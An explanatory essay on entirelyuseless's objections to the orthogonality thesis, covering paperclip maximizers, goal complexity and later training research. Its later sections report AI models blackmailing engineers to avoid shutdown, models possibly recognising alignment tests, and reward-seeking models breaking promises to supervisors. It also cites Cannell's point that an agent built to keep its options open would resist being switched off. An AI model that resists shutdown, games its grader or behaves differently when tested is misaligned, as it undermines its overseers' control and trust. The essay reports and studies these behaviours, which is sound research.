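# entirelyuseless's arguments against the orthogonality thesis

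## What does the orthogonality thesis say, and which part did entirelyuseless dispute?

According to the orthogonality thesis, a mind's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it could ultimately want, so a machine could outthink every human and care only about making paperclips. Writers on AI safety use the thesis to answer the common hope that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would also see what is right and act on it. The pseudonymous commenter entirelyuseless, who wrote on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, accepted the thesis as a claim about possible minds but doubted that it holds for the machines people can make.

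### Bostrom's definition

The standard wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom wrote that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that in principle "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with "more or less any final goal". In geometry, "orthogonal" means "at right angles". On a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, nearly every point stands for an agent that could exist.

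A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Most of what people want in a day is a means to something else. For example, someone saves money to buy a house, and wants the house so that their children have somewhere to grow up. If the wish for the children to do well serves no further purpose, it is a final goal. The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals. Neither side disputes that a more intelligent agent will often change its means because it finds better ones.

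Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He illustrates this with an imaginary man, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather face agony next Tuesday than a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, since the man might still plan brilliantly around his preference, and Bostrom counts the planning as intelligence.

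Defining "intelligent" to include having sensible aims would make the thesis false by definition, but it would not address what the thesis claims. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), illustrates this with Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that enclose a star to capture its energy. A machine that can build them has the same power over the world whether or not people call it intelligent. The AI Alignment Forum carries the same article, last updated in February 2025, and lists Eliezer Yudkowsky first among the article's editors.

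Bostrom's phrase "more or less" allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold complicated aims. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could rewrite itself, would probably not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom regards these as minor qualifications, and they do not affect the example that everyone in this debate uses.

That example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom mentions it alongside an AI that counts the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and one that calculates the digits of pi forever. The paperclip maximizer is dangerous even without any malice, because people and the things they need are made of matter that could become paperclips. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes so that an agent's choices can be described as seeking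 the highest score. The paperclip maximizer's utility function counts paperclips, so it ranks a world with 1,001 paperclips above a world with 1,000, whatever else is different about the two.

### Possible, buildable, likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for several claims of very different strength, and entirelyuseless's position makes little sense until they are separated.

The most modest claim, which Arbital calls the weak form, is that a paperclip maximizer is possible. Arbital supports it with a thought experiment. Suppose that aliens credibly offered a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out what to do. They would ask ordinary factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would yield and whether another plan would yield more. An agent that simply wanted paperclips could ask the same questions without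 any payment, so at least one possible mind design is a paperclip maximizer.

The weak form is hard to deny, because the denial has to cover every possible design. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stated it as the claim that for any goal, there exists a possible AI that will try to carry it out. The post itself presented the thesis as the idea that an AI's goals and its core intelligence "can be cleanly factored apart", like an engine and a steering wheel. That is a claim about how AIs are built, and it could easily be false. An AI whose goals and skills were hopelessly tangled would refute it without refuting the weak form.

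A stronger claim, roughly Arbital's strong form of the thesis, is that there is "no extra difficulty or complication" in the existence of an agent that pursues a given goal, such as a paperclip maximizer, beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. Some goals are impossible whatever the incentive, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, but making paperclips is feasible. So, according to the strong form, a paperclip maximizer doesn't need a blind spot that stops it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and it can be just as capable as an equally powerful mind that makes paperclips for pay.

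The strong form measures difficulty by how hard it is to work out which actions lead to paperclips. How a programmer gives the machine that goal is a separate problem, and Arbital concedes that some designs cannot be given some goals. Its example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical model of an agent that can care only about what comes in through its senses, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily alter that design to make it care about the number of diamonds in the world. A goal that is easy to pursue can therefore still be hard to give to a machine. In *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of Bostrom's thesis written mainly for philosophers, Stuart Armstrong likewise argues separately that agents with almost any goal can exist and that humans could build them.

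The boldest claim is that people are likely to build a paperclip maximizer, or something as indifferent to human welfare. Neither Bostrom's definition nor Arbital's includes this, and Arbital says explicitly that the thesis makes no claim about what a human researcher would want to build. The likelihood depends on how engineers make AI systems, what their customers ask for, and perhaps which systems survive competition with others. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a later LessWrong post, addresses the last of these factors. It grants that reasoning alone cannot make a mind adopt a goal, but argues that competition favours agents whose goals are tied to intelligence itself, such as learning more about the world and keeping options open. If so, the agents that win in the long run would pursue neither paperclips nor human morality.

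Someone can accept the first claim and still reject the last. In 1939, Ernest Vincent Wright published an English novel written without the letter e. A reader can know this and still be sure that the next novel on the shelf will be full of e's, because ordinary writing produces them and hardly any novelist has a reason to avoid them. Similarly, a person can grant that a paperclip maximizer is a possible mind and think it very improbable that any laboratory will ever switch one on. "Possible" can also mean "possible with great effort", as it did for Wright, who had to work around the missing letter in every sentence.

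*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses AI safety advocates of a motte-and-bailey argument, which means defending a safe claim when challenged and relying on a riskier one the rest of the time. The safe claim is that high intelligence can go with almost any motivation, and the riskier one is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI. The post partly blames misleading language in the founding papers.

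The charge seems about half fair when applied to Bostrom. In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, he warns that the thesis is about logical possibility and does not make it "practically easy" to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. But a reader who remembers only that goals and intelligence "can freely vary" may well assume that anyone could set an AI's goals easily. The modest claim is still useful. If a paperclip maximizer is possible, then intelligence by itself does not guarantee good behaviour, and engineers who fail to give an AI decent aims cannot count on the AI to acquire them unaided. The claim does not establish how likely engineers are to fail.

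### What entirelyuseless wrote

The main statement of entirelyuseless's view is a long comment on Jacob Cannell's 2015 LessWrong article *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. Cannell described the brain as a general learner that starts with a small innate value system and learns nearly everything else from experience. entirelyuseless agreed with the article and said it had helped clarify some ideas they already held.

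The authorship of that comment is unconfirmed because the archived thread omits commenters' names. A second LessWrong account, entirelyuseless2, has published comments but no posts. Its link to the first account is also unconfirmed, since its profile shows no dates and does not mention an earlier account. Similar wording in two comments weakly supports the link. The 2015 comment opens with "I think this article is correct" and goes on to offer "a simple intuitive argument". A comment by entirelyuseless2 opens with "I think this post is basically correct" and offers "a brief intuitive argument" that more intelligent computers would mostly carry on computing and attempt nothing in particular. A personal blog also uses the name, but its connection to either account is unconfirmed too.

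Near the start of the 2015 comment, entirelyuseless allowed that the thesis could well hold for the whole range of minds that might exist, but suggested that it was "false in practice", because it may not be feasible to program a goal like maximizing paperclips directly. entirelyuseless made both claims tentatively and did not dispute the weak form of the thesis, which is the first claim.

The comment's argument that a paperclip maximizer "is simply not intelligent" amounts, given the concession that follows it, to a prediction about how a machine capable of abstract thought would in fact respond to advice. entirelyuseless argued that if an extremely reliable speaker told an intelligent machine that stopping would be good, the machine would believe the speaker and stop. Taken alone, this looks like a denial that an intelligent machine could go on making paperclips. But in the next paragraph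 entirelyuseless conceded that in principle "it is easy to see that this argument cannot be conclusive," since a machine could understand the speaker perfectly well and dismiss the advice as absurd.

Cannell and entirelyuseless disagreed about what people could build, but Cannell's reply confirms that they never disagreed about what is possible in principle. Cannell called the thesis "probably mostly true in a theoretical sense" and agreed that a real machine is much more likely to have some goals than others.

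The comment gives two reasons to doubt this. The first is that, if the prediction about the reliable speaker is right, a paperclip maximizer would have trouble keeping its goal once it understood enough. That would count against Arbital's strong form, because Arbital accepts that any special difficulty in continuing to pursue paperclips would contradict the thesis as its defenders intend it. The second is that "maximize paperclips" is too complicated a goal to put into a machine that starts with very simple values. This hardly affects the strong form, because a goal that is hard to install could still be as easy to pursue, once installed, as Arbital supposes.

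The word "directly" is also ambiguous. On a narrow reading, entirelyuseless was saying only that no programmer can write the goal into the code of a learning machine. Even if that is true, a paperclip maximizer could still come about another way, such as through training. Later in the comment, entirelyuseless drops the word "directly" and makes the broader claim that it "might be almost impossible" to program an AI with such a goal. Only the broader claim would make the thesis false in practice, and it needs much more support than the narrow one.

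Bostrom could have accepted a fair amount of this, having already allowed in the footnote on practical difficulty that a goal may be possible but hard to instil. The disagreement is over a remark Bostrom makes before stating the thesis, that an AI with a simple goal such as counting sand or making paperclips would be easier to create than one with human-like values. While entirelyuseless agreed with that ranking, and thought that programming an AI directly to "maximize human utility" would be even harder, they disputed that making paperclips was a simple goal. Bostrom treated it as a standard example of one, but entirelyuseless thought it was already far more complicated than anything a workable AI would start with.

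## Would an intelligent machine stop making paperclips if told that stopping was good?

entirelyuseless thought that it would, provided the speaker had earned enough trust. Their argument in the 2015 comment runs as follows:

1. An intelligent machine must understand abstract concepts, because otherwise it would fail simple tests of intelligence such as holding a conversation.
2. It can therefore understand the claim that it would be good for it "not to make any more paperclips".
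3. The speaker has already made 100 billion statements to the machine, and checks have shown each to be at least 99.999% likely to be true.
4. So the machine will almost certainly believe this statement as well.
5. It will then stop making paperclips, even if it was making them before.

entirelyuseless wrote that anything that could not follow this process would not be "intelligent in any meaningful sense". They conceded that the machine might answer "How utterly absurd!!!!" and insist that nothing was good or meaningful for it except making paperclips. They still trusted the argument, because abstract reasoners seem to treat claims about "good" like other facts about the world, and they expected the machine to do the same.

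The first two steps raise few problems and are easier to defend than the later ones. Language models can already hold conversations and discuss at length what is good. Bostrom's narrow sense of intelligence doesn't require conversation, so a brilliant planner might be unable to converse, but a machine that had to outmanoeuvre people would need to know what they mean by "good".

### Would the machine believe the speaker?

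At one statement per second, the speaker's 100 billion statements would take more than 3,000 years. If each had exactly a 99.999% chance of being true, about a million of them would probably be false.

To test the argument, someone in the thread under Cannell's article asked whether entirelyuseless would give them $100,000 if they "spouted 100 billion true statements" and then said that giving them the money would be good.

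None of the commenters who answered refused outright. One would pay if the earlier statements had been useful, non-obvious advice, but would find the request for money "extremely suspicious" after a long run of trivial statements, because it would not fit the speaker's pattern of behaviour. Another would pay if the statements had covered many kinds of situation, because the record would then also give reason to trust the speaker about money, and added that the statements would probably be worth much more than $100,000. A third would probably pay $100,000 but not $100 billion, and pointed out that a statement is weaker evidence that something is true when the speaker stands to gain from being believed.

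The most damaging reply used game theory to argue that a person who would pay can be exploited by any agent that wants the money and can easily produce 100 billion true statements. A computer could do that with simple arithmetic. Another commenter answered that such a person might already be doing something similar by giving money to people whose claims they believe.

Some invented numbers show how serious the problem could be. Suppose a million speakers have identical records. One percent of them, or 10,000, are schemers who built up their records in order to make the request, and all of them make it. The other 990,000 are honest, and only one in 10,000 of them makes such a request, which adds 99 more. The listener would then face 10,099 requests, about 99% of them from schemers, and couldn't use the records to tell the two groups apart because they are identical.

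The result depends heavily on how often honest speakers make such requests. If one honest speaker in ten did, there would be 99,000 honest requests, and the chance that a given request came from a schemer would fall to about 9%. The result also depends on how many schemers would bother, since few people would give away 100 billion valuable statements to gain $100,000.

A paperclip maximizer has more reason for suspicion than the person with $100,000, which is a problem for entirelyuseless's argument. An intelligent machine would know that if it is about to turn everything into paperclips, everyone alive has a motive to talk it out of doing so, and that making 100 billion true statements would be well worth the effort to them.

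entirelyuseless could repair the step by choosing a different speaker. The speaker might gain nothing from the machine's decision, or might have given costly advice many times before and been right each time. People believe surprising things on good authority, and an intelligent machine presumably could too. The objection shows that a long record isn't enough by itself, but it leaves open the possibility that some speaker could convince the machine.

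### Would the belief make it stop?

If the machine believes the speaker, what it believes depends on what "good for you" means. When a doctor tells a patient that a drug would be good for them, the doctor usually assumes that the patient wants to be healthy. The same words, said to a paperclip maximizer, could mean that stopping would yield more paperclips. That might be true if, for example, the machine were using steel that a more efficient factory needed. The machine would stop, but it would still be a paperclip maximizer and would start again as soon as doing so would produce more paperclips.

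The verified record makes this reading more plausible. A machine can check advice about making paperclips by counting the paperclips. It is much less clear how it or anyone else could check 100 billion claims about what is good in a sense unrelated to paperclips. If the record consists of claims about steel and shipping, the machine has only limited reason to trust the speaker about ethics.

entirelyuseless seems to have meant more than advice about production. On a moral reading, the speaker is telling the machine that it ought to stop whatever it wants. But the machine could believe this and carry on. People do something similar when they agree that it would be good to give more to charity and then don't. This differs from the case that entirelyuseless raised against their own argument. The machine that answers "How utterly absurd!!!!" has rejected the claim, whereas this one accepts it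 and is not moved by it.

The reason entirelyuseless gave for trusting the argument doesn't help here. If machines treat claims about good like other facts, they will probably believe them on good evidence. But other facts don't usually motivate anyone by themselves. When a train leaves matters only to someone with some interest in it, such as wanting to catch it. A machine that believed "stopping would be good" as just another fact would need a further reason to act on it.

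In a thought experiment, Arbital considers an agent that makes paperclips for money. Such an agent would have no reason to continue if the payments ended, and it might quit if someone convinced it that the work was harming something it cared about more. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has no further purpose to appeal to. Arbital similarly suggests that a person could work out how to be nice to someone if the reward were a billion dollars. That person would need to understand niceness well, but would not need to care about it. A paperclip maximizer might understand "good" in the same way and use its understanding to predict or manipulate people.

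Another commenter in the thread under Cannell's article doubted that a machine would come to care about goodness just by acquiring the concept. They argued that abstract concepts need grounding in "features", patterns a learner can detect in what it observes. Reasoners usually form more abstract concepts to explain those patterns. "Gene", for example, was useful before anyone knew what genes were made of, because it explained how visible traits passed from parents to children. If a concept never connects back to features, a reasoner will usually dismiss it as useless speculation.

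The commenter granted that a programmer might have a machine infer "goodness" from data about the world and human opinions of it, and then tell the machine to maximize it. But the commenter said this would need sophisticated machinery that they had not seen in any literature. The programmer would also have given the machine the goal of goodness, which is quite different from a paperclip maximizer adopting that goal because somebody told it to stop. One reader replied that they did not understand what the commenter meant.

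The best defence of entirelyuseless is that beliefs and goals may be less separate than these objections assume. In a later LessWrong discussion, one participant suggested that a human goal is often roughly the same as a deep-rooted belief that achieving it would be good. If a machine's goal of making paperclips were partly a belief that making them was good, evidence that stopping was better could weaken the goal directly. Another participant objected that the orthogonality thesis treats goals as independent of factual beliefs.

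So whether a machine acts on its belief that stopping is good depends on how the machine works. If a program scores every plan by counting paperclips, a belief about goodness can't change the score. A machine that learned both its goals and its beliefs from experience might store them together, and this is closer to the kind Cannell described. The argument is therefore more convincing about some machines that people might build than about intelligence in general.

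### Are there facts about what is good?

The trusted-speaker argument also assumes that the speaker is telling the truth. If "good" meant only "in line with what the listener wants", it would normally be false to tell a paperclip maximizer that stopping was good, and a reliable speaker would have no reason to say so. If "good" is meant morally, the argument needs something like moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants.

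entirelyuseless2, whose link to the first account is unconfirmed, held a view of this kind. In a comment about living forever, they accused Yudkowsky of wrongly thinking that good and evil are "arbitrary in themselves" and that only human preference can judge them. They also accused Yudkowsky of an excessive personal preference for life, and thought that the two mistakes together had led to the conclusion that living forever is important. Their own view was that good and evil "have something to do with what is and what can be". If so, there could be a fact about whether a machine should stop, and a trustworthy speaker could report it.

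Another LessWrong comment, whose author is unconfirmed, more specifically describes good as whatever "tends to cause tendencies towards itself". Survival is one example. According to the comment, it is no accident that a tendency to kill oneself cannot evolve, since killing oneself is bad. This account links goodness to motivation, because over time good things would produce agents inclined towards them. But that could take many generations, and it doesn't explain why one machine would change course after hearing one sentence. It may also give the wrong answer about paperclips. A paperclip maximizer that protected its goal and built more machines like itself would be causing tendencies towards making paperclips, so its work might count as good on this account.

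A later moral-realist post on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a similar case to entirelyuseless's, but without the trusted speaker. It compares the paperclip maximizer to a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it thinks is false. Although we can imagine such a being, and some intelligent creationists are a little like it, we should expect a very intelligent AI to work out that evolution is true, because it can reason generally. Likewise, the post argues, imagining a brilliant paperclip maximizer tells us little about what an agent 100,000 times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would conclude.

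This is a fair objection to anyone who moves from "we can imagine it" to "we should expect it". But the comparison with evolution covers only belief. A creationist who accepts evolution changes their mind about the history of life, but may still want most of what they wanted before. To conclude that the AI would give up paperclips, a moral realist must also claim that recognizing a moral truth brings some motivation to act on it.

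A LessWrong post about Bostrom's paper discusses this extra premise. It argues that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of the graph of goals and intelligence, contrary to what Bostrom claims, because an agent intelligent enough to discover them could not remain indifferent to them. Entirelyuseless concedes that the orthogonality thesis may well be true in principle. But if every sufficiently intelligent agent must act on moral truths, a brilliant paperclip maximizer is impossible, and the thesis is false in principle as well as in practice. To keep the concession, entirelyuseless would need the weaker premise that the machines people are likely to build will usually act on what they believe to be good.

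In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong tried to get people who assume that a smart AI would find the right morality to give positive arguments for that view. entirelyuseless at least tries to give one. On the weaker premise, much of that argument becomes a question about how real machines behave.

### Ethical training in Claude

Experiments on language models now provide some evidence about that question. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how training affects the behavior of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In earlier research, some AI models placed in fictional ethical dilemmas had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials.

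Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a research summary, describes an experiment in which training a model on examples of good behaviour that included ethical deliberation cut its blackmail rate from 22% to 3%. Training on the same examples without the deliberation cut it only to 15%.

Another experiment used training examples quite different from the blackmail test, with the user rather than the model facing the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model learned to give thoughtful advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Clauday reports that 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of examples imitating the test. The advice also improved results on a separate assessment of the model's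 behaviour.

These results give entirelyuseless some support, because the models learned to advise others about what was right and their own conduct improved. The commenter who worried about grounding had not seen a machine that could learn a concept of goodness from data and act on it. Language models learn to use the word "good" from human writing, and at least some training can connect that knowledge to their behavior.

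However, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in the test even though it could presumably have explained why blackmail was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on artificial scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone there but still misbehaved in situations unlike its training. One LessWrong commenter suggested that the advice training might have made models more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test. If so, part of the improvement could come from recognizing tests rather than from caring more about what is right.

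Kutasov and colleagues changed the models through further training, whereas entirelyuseless's paperclip maximizer is supposed to change its conduct because it hears and believes one statement. Anthropic also chose which advice the models would learn to give. A company that trained a model on arguments for making paperclips whatever the consequences might well push the model's conduct in the opposite direction.

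A closer test would start with a model that already pursued a pointless goal. Researchers could have an adviser give it accurate and useful advice for a long time, then tell it that stopping would be good. If the model stopped, they would still need to find out why. It might have come to care about what was good, or it might only have learned to obey advisers with good records. In the second case, a dishonest adviser with the same record could get it to start again.

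## Is "maximize paperclips" too complicated a goal to build into a learning machine?

entirelyuseless's second reason for doubting that anyone will build a paperclip maximizer has nothing to do with whether the machine would listen to advice. It concerns how the machine would get its goal in the first place, and it rests on Cannell's theory of how people come to want what they want.

### The newborn machine

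In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell describes a machine that starts with a rough bias towards some kinds of internal program, an initial utility function, and a learning algorithm. The machine senses the world, acts on it, and keeps rewriting its internal program to score better on the utility function. Before it has any experience, it contains a small amount of code for learning and very little else.

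Cannell thinks the brain is a machine of this kind. On the rival view, evolved modularity, the brain is a collection of innate programs that evolution shaped for particular jobs, such as recognizing faces or watching for predators. Cannell cites as evidence an experiment in which researchers rewired ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the region that normally handles sound. The region developed features typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not quite as well as usual. Cannell also argues that the genome can hold only a limited amount of information, which leaves little room for detailed innate programs.

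entirelyuseless inferred from this that human beings have "an extremely simple value system" and learn everything else. On this view, the AIs that people can most feasibly build will probably be similar. "Maximize paperclips" is much more complicated than anything such a machine would start with, so a programmer could hardly build it in.

"Maximize paperclips" takes two words to state, but it is a complicated goal to build into a machine that has not yet learned anything, because the machine doesn't know any words. If it sees through a camera, the programmer must write a rule that picks out paperclips of any size and material, in any light, and distinguishes them from photographs of paperclips. The rule must also keep count of paperclips that are out of view. A rule such as "look for things you predicted badly" is far easier to write, because it refers only to inputs and predictions, which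 the machine has from the start.

The claim about human beings is the weakest part of the inference, and it goes further than Cannell's own. Cannell's article describes the innate learning and reward machinery as "somewhat complicated". When entirelyuseless predicted that feasible AIs would have simple values, Cannell replied, "I hope not too simple!" In another LessWrong discussion, a critic told Cannell that large parts of human values must be innate, because a small genetic difference seems to be enough to make some people sociopaths however well their parents raise them. The critic also asked why calves can walk within minutes of birth, and why parrots do better than cats at language tasks despite having much smaller brains. These points make the description "extremely simple" hard to defend, though they don't show that evolution gave people anything as specific as a love of paperclips.

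If "maximize human utility" is even harder to program directly, as entirelyuseless thought, the inference also means that engineers can't protect people by writing human welfare into the machine. They would have to start it off with something simple and rely on experience to teach it to care about people, as upbringing teaches most children.

### Cannell's replies

Cannell agreed that a paperclip maximizer's goal is relatively complex and thought it "pretty unlikely" that anyone would create one by accident while aiming at something else. But Cannell argued that a universal learning machine can have any utility function. Its makers would specify an approximate initial utility function, then train the machine "in just the right way" to produce the final one. Cannell granted that this could be much harder than programming a goal, but thought it could produce just as wide a range of goals.

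Cannell's example was evolution, which produced humans who roughly carry out the goal "be fruitful and multiply". If evolution could do that, people could probably make a learning machine whose goal was to "be fruitful and multiply paperclips".

This is a good answer to the narrow claim that nobody can program the goal directly, but a weaker one to the broader claim that such a machine is almost impossible to make, because the difficulty may lie in finding the right training. The example of evolution also gives some support to the broader claim. Natural selection acted on reproduction for an immense time, yet it produced creatures who want food, sex, friends and respect, and who often choose to have fewer children than they could. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* points out that people invent birth control and build monasteries. Someone who trained a machine to multiply paperclips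 might likewise end up with one that cared about something else that went along with paperclips during training, such as the sight of a busy factory.

Cannell's more worrying reply was that the danger had always lain in simple goals rather than in maximizing paperclips. Simple goals are easier to specify, so Cannell considered them more likely. Two examples were "maximize knowledge" and Wissner-Gross's proposal that an agent should maximize its future freedom of action, which roughly means keeping as many options open as it can. Cannell expected both to produce very dangerous agents. A machine built only to maximize knowledge could use every power station on Earth for its experiments, and one built only to keep its options open would resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

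Cannell compared the likely result to a sociopath and thought the film *Ex Machina* illustrated it better than the paperclip story. Human values probably include something like simple curiosity and a drive for control. Cannell knew of early ideas for programming both, but of no realistic proposal for programming altruism. A machine modelled on the brain might therefore be curious and controlling without caring about anyone, or it might care about one person, such as its creator, and behave strangely when that person died.

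Another commenter had noticed that machine learning researchers tend to dismiss the paperclip story by saying that nobody will program a general AI's goals that way. The commenter thought this objection was fair but missed the point, since most standard arguments about AI risk still apply to a machine that learns its goals. Someone else in the thread replied that a better example was overdue. So even if entirelyuseless was right about paperclips, the risk the example was meant to illustrate remains.

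One participant suggested building machines that maximize neither paperclips nor human utility. Engineers could build machines for limited jobs and leave people to combine the results. Nobody wants a driverless car, for example, that takes them where it guesses they would like to go. A machine with a limited job doesn't need to be altruistic, as long as its owners can override it. Cannell doubted that customers would settle for passive systems that only answer questions, because people will want agents that create wealth for them. The participant's proposal allows agents, but only under firm limits, which a competitor might be tempted to loosen.

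### How much rarer is a complicated goal?

Both entirelyuseless and Cannell assumed that simpler goals are more likely. If goals arise at random, and each extra bit (yes-or-no choice) needed to specify a goal halves its chance of arising, then even a small difference in complexity would make entirelyuseless right by a wide margin. For example, if "maximize paperclips" takes 20 more bits to specify than "maximize knowledge", it would be 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times less likely to arise. Twenty bits is about enough to store two and a half letters of ordinary computer text.

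But designers choose goals on purpose. Someone typing nine random lower-case letters would produce "paperclip" about once in 5.4 trillion attempts, yet the word is common in stationery catalogues because people type it deliberately. Similarly, a manufacturer that wanted a machine to make paperclips would try to give it that goal, however many bits it took to specify. Few people would want the machine to make paperclips without limit, but they could easily want a great many and forget to say when to stop.

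The number of bits also depends on what the machine has already learned. If a model has learned a million concepts from reading, and training can attach a goal to any one of them, then picking one out takes about 20 bits, whichever it is. "Paperclip" then takes no more bits than "knowledge", because the model has already learned what a paperclip is. Today's language models are much closer to this case than to Cannell's newborn machine, since developers train them on huge amounts of text before training them to carry out tasks.

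The same reasoning weakens entirelyuseless's pessimism about human welfare. A model trained on a lot of text about what is good for people has a concept of it, and training might attach a goal to that concept. But actions that are good for people are usually also actions that people rate highly, so a training process that rewards those actions may instead attach the goal to the concept of what people rate highly.

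### Do goals stay fixed as a mind grows?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* draws on Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis, which gives a different reason to expect goals and intelligence to be linked. Oblique lines are neither parallel nor at right angles to each other. Taylor claims that a mind's goals tend to shift as it becomes more intelligent, but that different minds don't all end up with the same goals.

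According to one argument, the goal is too complicated because a machine has to express it in terms of some picture of the world, and learning changes that picture. A machine that came to think in terms of particles and fields would find no sharp line between a paperclip and any other piece of bent wire. It would have to decide what to count as a paperclip, and its old goal might not determine the answer.

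Another argument is that we can't separate an agent's beliefs from its goals by looking only at its choices. Suppose carrying an umbrella causes one unit of annoyance. One person thinks rain is 20% likely and would find getting wet 10 units annoying, while another thinks rain is 40% likely and would find it only 5 units annoying. Both expect 2 units of annoyance without the umbrella, so both carry it. If greater intelligence changes an agent's beliefs, and the division between beliefs and goals is partly arbitrary, it is hard to be sure that its goals have stayed the same. This argument is suggestive at best, because a programmer who wrote a separate rule for counting paperclips would know exactly which part of the program was the goal.

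Taylor's view also bears on complexity, because a goal takes less information to specify if it reuses parts that the mind already has. This supports Cannell's case for "maximize knowledge", since any learning machine already has a part that tracks how accurate its predictions are. It supports entirelyuseless's argument only while the machine has not yet learned the concept of paperclips.

While Taylor argues only that goals will shift, the selection-pressure post argues that they will shift towards valuing intelligence itself. It argues that a paperclip maximizer would need all the science and strategy that its rivals need, but would also have to keep translating between its physics and its old idea of a paperclip, and refuse improvements to itself that threatened the goal. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake could skip this extra work and, given enough time, win.

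The argument holds only if the extra work is large enough to matter, and entirelyuseless gives no estimate. If it took a billionth of the machine's computing power, a head start of one day could easily outweigh it. Entirelyuseless acknowledges that a machine with a pointless goal might win early and shut out its rivals for good, but replies that staying in control would still take a lot of hard thinking. A paperclip maximizer, however, would be willing to do that thinking for the sake of the paperclips. One reader also doubted that competition favours intelligence at all, arguing that ants are enormously successful and that swarms of simple, fast-copying programs might beat a few brilliant ones.

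A critic in the discussion of the post objected that even the strong form of the orthogonality thesis only describes what someone with a deep understanding of minds could build from scratch. The critic called the idea that competition makes all goals equally likely "trivially false" and said the thesis doesn't imply it. This is a fair defence of Bostrom and Arbital, but it doesn't refute entirelyuseless's conclusion about practice. The misunderstanding also seems common. In a small poll quoted in the discussion, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one.

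### Which goals does training favour?

Selection shapes present-day AI systems mostly during training. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out Trait Selection Decomposition, a way to measure which pressures in this process make a trait spread.

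A trait can spread during training even if the reward doesn't depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment on a very simple artificial learner that faced 512 prompts and chose among 16 actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden measure of each action's quality. The actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality but didn't affect the reward. The trait became more common during training, but when it was correlated with poor quality instead, it became rarer. To see why, suppose half of a model's answers have some trait, and training multiplies the frequency of those answers by 1.2 and of the rest by 0.8. After one round, 60% of the answers will have the trait, whatever the reason they scored higher.

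*Physics of RL* applies similar reasoning to reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and aiming for that. In its mathematical model, an AI can succeed at a task either by reward-seeking or by learning a skill specific to that task. Reward-seeking can be useful on every task, so practice on one may help with the next. The more varied the training, the more likely reward-seeking is to become dominant, even if it was very rare at the start. This changes what the earlier arithmetic implies, because if each round of training doubled a goal's odds relative to other goals, 20 rounds would cancel a million-to-one handicap. Paperclip-making would rarely be reinforced in this way, because it earns no reward on most tasks. The model makes several assumptions that its author calls unrealistic, including that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does nothing to improve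 reward-seeking.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides the best direct evidence. A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers further trained copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers used training documents instead of prompts because a model might disbelieve a prompt or recognize it as a test.

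They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was also more likely to use the programming style the grader supposedly favored across 14 coding tests, although the strength of this trend varied between tests.

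The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motivations that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

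The o3 results partly support entirelyuseless. As far as the tests show, training strengthened a broad tendency that is useful on almost any task, not a goal as peculiar as maximizing paperclips. But "do what the grader rewards" is not simple in entirelyuseless's sense. A machine that hadn't learned anything yet couldn't have that goal, because it wouldn't know what a grader was. The o3 versions could act on it only because they had already learned a lot about how people train and test AI systems. This fits the case where training attaches a goal to a concept the machine has already learned, which is where entirelyuseless's argument from complexity is weakest.

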